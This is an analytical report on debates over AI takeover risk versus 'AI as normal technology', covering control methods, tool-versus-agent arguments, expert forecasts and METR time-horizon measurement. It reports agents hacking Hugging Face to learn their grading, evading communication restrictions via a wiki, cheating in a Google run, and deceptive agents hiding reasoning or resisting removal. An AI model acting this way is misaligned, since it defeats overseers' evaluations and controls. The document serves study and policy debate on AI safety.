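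Part of the factories' delay had physical causes that apply less well to software. A factory building lasts for decades, whereas a company can give millions of people a new AI model in one day, on computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release has removed one barrier, but they think it has sped up diffusion only slightly, because having access to a product is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

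The organisational delay carries over much better. A hospital that buys a diagnostic agent still has to decide who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes. Much of what the staff know is unwritten, so the agent cannot learn it from documents. Even large savings may not force a change. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

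But AI agents, unlike electric motors, can help with the reorganisation, for example by writing the software that connects them to a company's other systems. Reorganisation is also easiest where the work is already digital, a computer can check the result and few laws apply, as in software engineering and AI research. Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, that AI was advancing very rapidly in both fields and that his audience had faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did. The electricity comparison is therefore a good guide to hospitals and courts but a poor one to AI companies, where *AI 2027* and many other takeover stories begin.

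### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They argue that talk of "superintelligence" confuses the two. People who fear superintelligence often place animals, humans and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, and infer that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. But human biology has barely changed since prehistory, and people have become powerful enough to alter the planet's climate because their tools and knowledge have improved. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI instead of with people working unaided.

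On this view, humans lose control of AI in two steps. Greater capability first brings AI systems more power, and the systems then act against human interests. Many alignment researchers doubt that anyone can prevent the increase in power, so they try to give AI systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capability rise but stop it from turning into power. Suppose a model can plan a company's finances better than the company's finance director. As long as the model can only write recommendations, it is a good adviser to the director. It gains power over the company when somebody lets it make payments.

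The distinction between capability and power is less clear for abilities that a model can use to gain power. Unlike a model that excels at diagnosing disease, one that excels at breaking into computers can give itself access that nobody granted, and one that excels at persuasion can talk an employee into handing over a password. Much therefore depends on how good AI can become at hacking and persuasion.

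Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They considered earlier tests of AI persuasion too easy because the subjects had little to lose. One test asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many might do anyway. They also think few important tasks resemble chess, in which a human partner can add almost nothing to a computer program. Where people are too slow, as in parts of controlling a nuclear reactor, they think engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

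Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had not meant a biological limit. Expert teams improve with training, data and software, and the two think such teams can already predict nearly everything that can be predicted about an election. This answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't settle how much the people contribute. If a team improves only because its software does, the people are in charge because they can overrule the software or switch it off, rather than because of their skill.

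### Control without trusting the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of AI control focus too much on two extremes. One is to train a model well and then let it decide what is safe. The other is to have a person approve every action. They expect this second approach to fail in most settings, because either the reviewers will start approving everything without thinking or a competitor will skip the reviews and win. They prefer methods that engineers have long used for other complicated systems.

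Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. Auditors can test the agent before it starts and every few months after that. Monitoring software can alert an employee when a payment looks unusual. A fail-safe can pause all payments if the agent malfunctions, and a circuit breaker can stop it once it has spent a set amount in an hour. Regulators introduced similar circuit breakers for share trading after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The company can also follow the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the access its job requires, and can delay each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it.

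None of these methods requires the agent to have the right aims. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They think businesses will want this supervision because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

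They also expect organisations to test agents on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Such tests could miss an agent that behaves well until it has more access. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of it. Those checks would become less effective if models learned to hide their reasoning.

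Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out an impact. The comparison supports more research, but it is not evidence that the answer about AI will be equally reassuring.

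Events in 2026 tested the claim that control is not particularly hard. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Better restrictions might have prevented this, which fits the case for external controls. But OpenAI's restrictions failed even though it had more expertise and more reason to be careful than most businesses that will use agents.

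### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Securing computer networks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to report software flaws would help against both human criminals and misaligned agents. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring a licence to build it or by banning open-weight models, which anyone can download.

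Kapoor and Narayanan first object that governments could not enforce nonproliferation for long. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To preserve that gap, governments would have to keep adding controls, perhaps including approval for every new model.

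Their second objection is that restrictions are brittle. If society depends on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect everyone, and if a dangerous model leaks, a country that relied on secrecy may have no other defence. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject justifying restrictions with estimates like Carlsmith's 5%, which they consider little more than personal judgments. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past cases, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

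The weakness of resilience is that much of the work remains undone. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US federal government is not known for coordinating this kind of work well. A delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it well, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could provide one. The conflict is sharper over open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan want powerful AI to be widely available to defenders, but they concede in the original essay that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so this part of their policy is safe only if their forecast is right.

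### Could developers build only tools?

An older proposal would limit AI through its design. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent could do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought even extremely powerful AI could work like Google Maps. It would find the action most likely to achieve an aim, explain the likely results and list alternatives, and a person would choose.

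The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a related idea, "comprehensive AI services", in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a computer chip, another test the design and a third estimate the cost. Some services could develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any single agent rewriting itself. Together, the services could match the abilities of a superintelligent agent, but none would need long-term goals for the world.

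The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools, because a system that waits for a person is slower and more expensive. A trading firm whose software only recommends trades will lose money to one whose software makes them. And if employees approve nearly every recommendation, their employer has little reason to keep paying them for it. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn and think. An agent can decide which data to examine or which experiment to run next, and learn from the result.

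Developers have since built the agents Gwern expected. The first version of ChatGPT was close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since it answered a question and then waited for the next one. Companies later gave their models search engines, command lines and permission to keep working without waiting for another prompt. The online shop's repair agent also illustrates Gwern's argument about intelligence, because a model that could not run the tests could not have checked whether its correction worked.

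In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92, with no human corrections during the final run. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the project's "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and that Google had neither published the code nor checked whether the agents had copied existing software. They still concluded that the project added to growing evidence that agents can work almost autonomously on some tasks for very long periods.

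Drexler was partly right about how such systems would look. Google's agents had specialised roles and worked on one defined project, which is closer to a set of services than to a single mind with plans for the world. But dividing up the work did not ensure that the agents did what Google intended. They had apparently cheated in an earlier run, so Google added measures against cheating, including an agent to detect it. Separate agents also do not necessarily stay separate. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, OpenAI agents in evaluations used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so.

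This record doesn't prove that the market will always choose agents. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI can develop in several directions, including ones that make teams of people more capable instead of replacing them. They think trying to automate all human labour is technically and economically unpromising. But they also write that Silicon Valley's main programme is "almost entirely" about automation, partly because of economic incentives, as we would expect if Gwern's argument is right.

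If the incentives do favour agents, keeping AI a tool would probably require laws. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes building powerful tools instead of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything people can. This would require a government to prevent companies from building certain systems, the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, although they also think AI should remain a tool.

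### AI inside the company that builds it

The 2026 critique *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain some of its readership but doesn't answer its argument. The journalist Derek Thompson more usefully separates AI's economic effects from its risks. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he considers its risks abnormal because even developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their economic and safety arguments are separate. Slow diffusion may protect a bookkeeper's job for years without making people safe from a dangerous agent.

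The most serious problem is that AI developers can use their own agents. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't need hospitals or banks to adopt its agents because it uses them for its own research. It has no customers to persuade and few working habits to change, so most of the barriers that slowed the adoption of electricity are missing.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI that improves its own design would still face limits outside the company developing it. It would need real-world experiments to discover new medicines or better economic policies, and people would still decide where to deploy it. This is a strong reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one to predictions of a takeover that begins inside the company, where the agents would already have large amounts of computing power and their developers' trust.

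The two have also qualified their position. The original essay presented the argument as valid however quickly AI methods improved. In a footnote to the guide, they conceded that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, though he added that he was not very worried about it. Their disagreement with those who expect a takeover has therefore narrowed, and much of it now depends on how much AI can speed up its own development.

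### Competition and safeguards

Another objection is that competition will push companies to drop the controls. An agent with broad permissions and few checks is cheaper to run, so a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with known solutions. Clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines once competed at the expense of safety, until regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused.

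Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped Waymo succeed. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Its rival Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Their explanation is plausible, but four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are a small sample, and car crashes are unusually easy to notice and to blame on a manufacturer. The essay contrasts self-driving cars with social media, whose harms are hard to trace to one product. Competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. An AI agent that quietly exceeds its permissions could be just as hard to police.

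Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason to expect a race between countries, because a country that adopts AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. However, an agent that copies itself across the internet would not stay in the country that released it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and unusual dynamics, although competition is likely to be most dangerous there. Armies face strong pressure to act faster than their rivals, and no regulator can fine both sides.

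### Agents that do not wait for permission

The slow spread of a technology limits its benefits more than its harms. A factory needed decades of reorganisation to profit fully from electricity, but faulty wiring could burn it down on the first day. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the equivalent point about deliberate misuse of AI, writing that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. The same is true of an agent that breaks into computer systems on its own initiative, which could harm even a hospital that had decided never to use AI.

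Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders have AI too. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and attackers could download these tools for free. Defenders still benefited greatly, because they could test their own systems from the inside and repair them. But when malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and teenagers brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

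A stronger reply is that an agent could do terrible damage by breaking into a hospital's network, but this would not put it in charge of the hospital, much less the country. To keep what it had gained, it would need computers, electricity and probably human helpers while people tried to remove it. This part of the distinction between capability and power holds even for an excellent hacker. But it does not support the claim that slow adoption keeps people safe, because the agent's opponents would have to find it and shut it down faster than it could spread.

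## How far apart are the two sides, and how have their predictions fared?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics: two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events. All eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were specialists whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for future events that might change their minds.

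The two sides' estimates barely moved. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

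Here an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than a takeover, since AI systems could permanently rule eight billion prosperous people without meeting the definition.

The two groups disagreed despite understanding each other's arguments. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could accurately list the other's best arguments. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after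 humans arrived.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or another severe outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

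### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might narrow the gap by 2030. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations instead of theory, would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

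Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of good news that would cut the estimate to 6.2%. To be consistent, the participant must raise the estimate to 29.7% if the good news doesn't come, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 25%. A sceptic who starts at 1% might go up to 3.4% after an alarming event, which more than triples the estimate but leaves it far below the other side's.

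The concerned group would learn most about AI risk from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems that did harm while seeking power. Neither group thought AI's near-term effect on the economy would be very informative. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, both would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but the 2026 break-ins are closer to the evidence the sceptics were looking for than anything available in 2023.

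### What larger panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to estimate probabilities. In May and June 2026 it asked about the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' answers for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

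The estimates for 2100 fall between those of the two groups in 2023, although the questions differ. The LEAP question would count mass deaths even if people stayed in charge, but not a takeover that killed few people. The fivefold difference between the scenarios suggests that the speed of progress matters more than the 2023 study implied. That study asked mostly about modest milestones, while LEAP's rapid scenario describes much greater change.

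Experts and superforecasters think smaller AI disasters are more likely than the public does. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI system to hold power afterwards.

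The experts' most common view of AI's overall importance resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to electricity's. They gave a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture's and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered this question in 2025 gave slightly higher estimates of AI's impact in 2026.

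The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These forecasts are about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report in *Introducing LEAP* of an earlier question with similar wording.

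### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, people who wrote *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November by three of the scenario's writers and both of the essay's writers, lists eleven points of agreement.

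The statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and thought AI might still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of that year.

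The two sides also agree on much of the policy. Both think that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, whistleblower protection and governments that understand the technology. Both also think a rapid rise in AI capability inside a secretive company would be dangerous.

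The two sides mainly disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. *AI 2027* argues that AI companies could do it by automating their own research, probably within ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would take a long period of learning from use in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides also disagree about control. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks restrictions and monitoring will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so alignment has to work. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay that the group rejects, including the claim that AI can be controlled without being aligned.

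The two sides also disagree about people's jobs. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, summarises a public debate held in May 2025. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in checking AI's work, but Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thought AI would soon do the checking better than people.

One prediction that both sides shared has already proved too cautious. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But according to Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and it had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. Mathematics is an easier case than biology because it needs no laboratory.

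### How well has *AI 2027* done?

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains so many dates and numbers. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable.

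The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders averaged the categories instead. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This is a serious objection because the whole scenario depends on that speed-up, whereas building data centres on schedule mainly shows that companies have the money to build them.

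By November, the scenario's worst result in February had become one of its best. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. METR's own range for the total was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

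Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers in the world working without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Their forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues said that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and 2030 by that November. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines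 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they later inferred in November. The latest dates therefore rest heavily on one report about one company, and another surprise could move them again.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He complains that many people who shortened their forecasts in November were only catching up with what AI companies had been reporting for months. He also describes a much more alarming prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within six to twelve months.

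### Predictions that were too slow

Within weeks, Cotra found that her forecasts for 2026 were too low. On 14 January she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a 24-hour time horizon, meaning that it would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It corrected this to about 12 hours in March, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model released two and a half months before Opus 4.6 had managed about five hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, but in 2025 the time horizon had doubled every three and a half months.

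The LEAP panel made a similar mistake. Its median expert expected the 80% time horizon, a stricter measure, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

Todd found the same pattern in other forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

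These results are strong evidence against predictions that AI was about to stall, at least for mathematics and software, but much weaker evidence against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected capability to keep rising. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Predictions that were too fast

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. Newport argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this didn't happen. Coding agents worked well, but nothing comparable appeared for other jobs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Altman's prediction was partly right, since he said only that this might happen and agents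 did change software work, but Newport is right that they didn't join the workforce more broadly.

Marcus told Newport that language models would never make such agents possible, a much stronger claim than Newport's. One bad year for agents is not enough to prove it. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months to come true would have done quite well.

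A few prominent predictions are still open. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open models would fade away.

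Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. That period is nearly over, but this test is loose enough for people to disagree about the result.

### Which evidence could settle the dispute?

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026) pointed out that US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, which seemed to fit the view that AI is a normal technology. It quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still couldn't do a single job from 2022 from start to finish. But *AI 2027* also expects ordinary economic conditions until strong AGI is close, so a calm labour market does little to show which side is right. The table lists the main disagreements and the evidence that could distinguish the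 two views.

| Disagreement | Those who expect a takeover | Those who expect a limited tool | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can companies build strong AGI in the laboratory? | Yes, probably within ten years | No, it requires long experience in the real world | Results on unfamiliar work that a computer cannot check |
| What happens when AI does AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Shortages of real-world data and other limits hold it back | The measured pace of progress inside AI companies |
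| What do high test scores show? | Some are important signs that automation is near | Little about whether AI can do a whole job | Comparisons of test scores with results at work |
| How long will AI stay unreliable? | Perhaps five years, probably less than ten | Much longer | Repeated attempts at the same task, and failures in ordinary use |
| How fast will advanced AI spread? | Quickly, once it can replace top experts | Over decades, with people supervising it | How much work AI does without supervision |
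| Is control enough without alignment? | No, superhuman AI will get around it | Yes, if people limit what AI can reach | Whether restrictions hold against capable agents |
| Can a misaligned agent gain lasting power? | Yes, if it is capable enough | Only if people let capability turn into power | Whether agents keep their access after people try to remove them |

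## Is the capability of AI levelling off?

If AI stopped improving before agents could win a conflict with people, the arguments about aims and control would matter much less. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this, but other sceptics do. Recent progress alone does not prove them wrong, because a technology can improve quickly right up until it runs short of money, electricity or useful training data.

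### The case for a plateau

Nathan Witkin brought several of these reasons together in June 2026, in Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*. He starts from a pattern that researchers have found on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Through the middle of the range, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the computation behind the model:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b differ from test to test. Every tenfold increase in C adds b points to the score. If b is 10, going from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as much computation. Near 100%, the curve flattens further.

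Companies have kept scores rising by increasing C enormously. Witkin cites an estimate that "effective" computation, which counts better methods as well as more chips, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He finds the results less impressive than one might expect from such an increase. His view is hard to assess because there is no agreed figure for how much progress a ten-thousandfold increase should produce.

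His doubts that the growth can continue are more concrete. He expected the largest cloud companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, which would leave construction dependent on outside investors. He also expected AI's demand for electricity to exceed available US capacity by 2028. The best downloadable models were only about three months behind the leading ones, so customers might switch to them and leave the leading companies with less money for the next round of training.

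Witkin added a political reason. The Trump administration had just suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice stopped all access, and he thought companies would raise capability more cautiously as a result. Stronger models still appeared. By 23 September METR had tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. The forecasts about money and electricity concern the next few years, so it is too early to judge them.

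Much of the progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This method suits mathematics and coding well, but no program can check whether a company chose the right merger partner. According to the research Witkin cites, using more computation for this kind of training brings little improvement in fields that depend more on knowledge.

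AI companies are trying to get round this by creating practice environments for office work, such as using business software or building financial models. Witkin doubts these will be enough. Users disagree about what a good result looks like, and businesses change, so expensive training could be out of date before it became useful. A capable person can learn a new task in a few days, whereas retraining a model may take months and millions of dollars. He admits that nobody can forecast any of this with much confidence.

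Other critics think language models lack something essential that more money would not supply. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that learning from text does not give a system an adequate model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. Gary Marcus has argued for even longer that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus assumed for the sake of argument that METR's famous graph of AI progress was carefully made, though he thought the test behind it had "a bunch of problems".

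If models lack an essential ingredient, they should make no progress on some important tasks. Mathematics seemed likely to be one of these until recently, but Marcus, who dismissed the forecast of rapid progress there, has turned out to be wrong. Even if the critics are right about language models, they could be wrong about agents. The harness around a model can include a calculator, a database or a program that checks proofs, so an agent may have abilities that its model lacks.

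### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary test scores are a poor way to look for a plateau, because no model can score above 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's alternative, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

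*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR does this with a suite of 228 tasks, nearly all related to software. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needed one hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get enough valid times, so it used an expert's figure instead.

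Each AI then attempts the same tasks several times without help. METR ignores how long the AI takes and records only whether it succeeds. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

In this equation, p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, while β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For example, an agent with an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6 has a time horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. It has a 77% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person 32 minutes and a 23% chance at one that takes eight and a half hours.

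METR posts its results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, though it skips some models for lack of staff time. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explained that a two-hour horizon means the AI can replace two hours of human labour, and that the AI itself usually finishes much sooner. Readers often take the figure to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. METR also stressed how imprecise the estimates are. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

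An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks near its time horizon tends to solve some of them every time and fail others every time. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task and found that in 83% of cases every attempt had the same result. The figure would have been about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability that METR's type of curve predicts.

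GPT-4, released in 2023, had an estimated horizon of four minutes. In 2026, Marcus gave the latest figure as sixteen hours, a 240-fold increase. Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster with newer models, and Newsroom America now puts the doubling time at four months.

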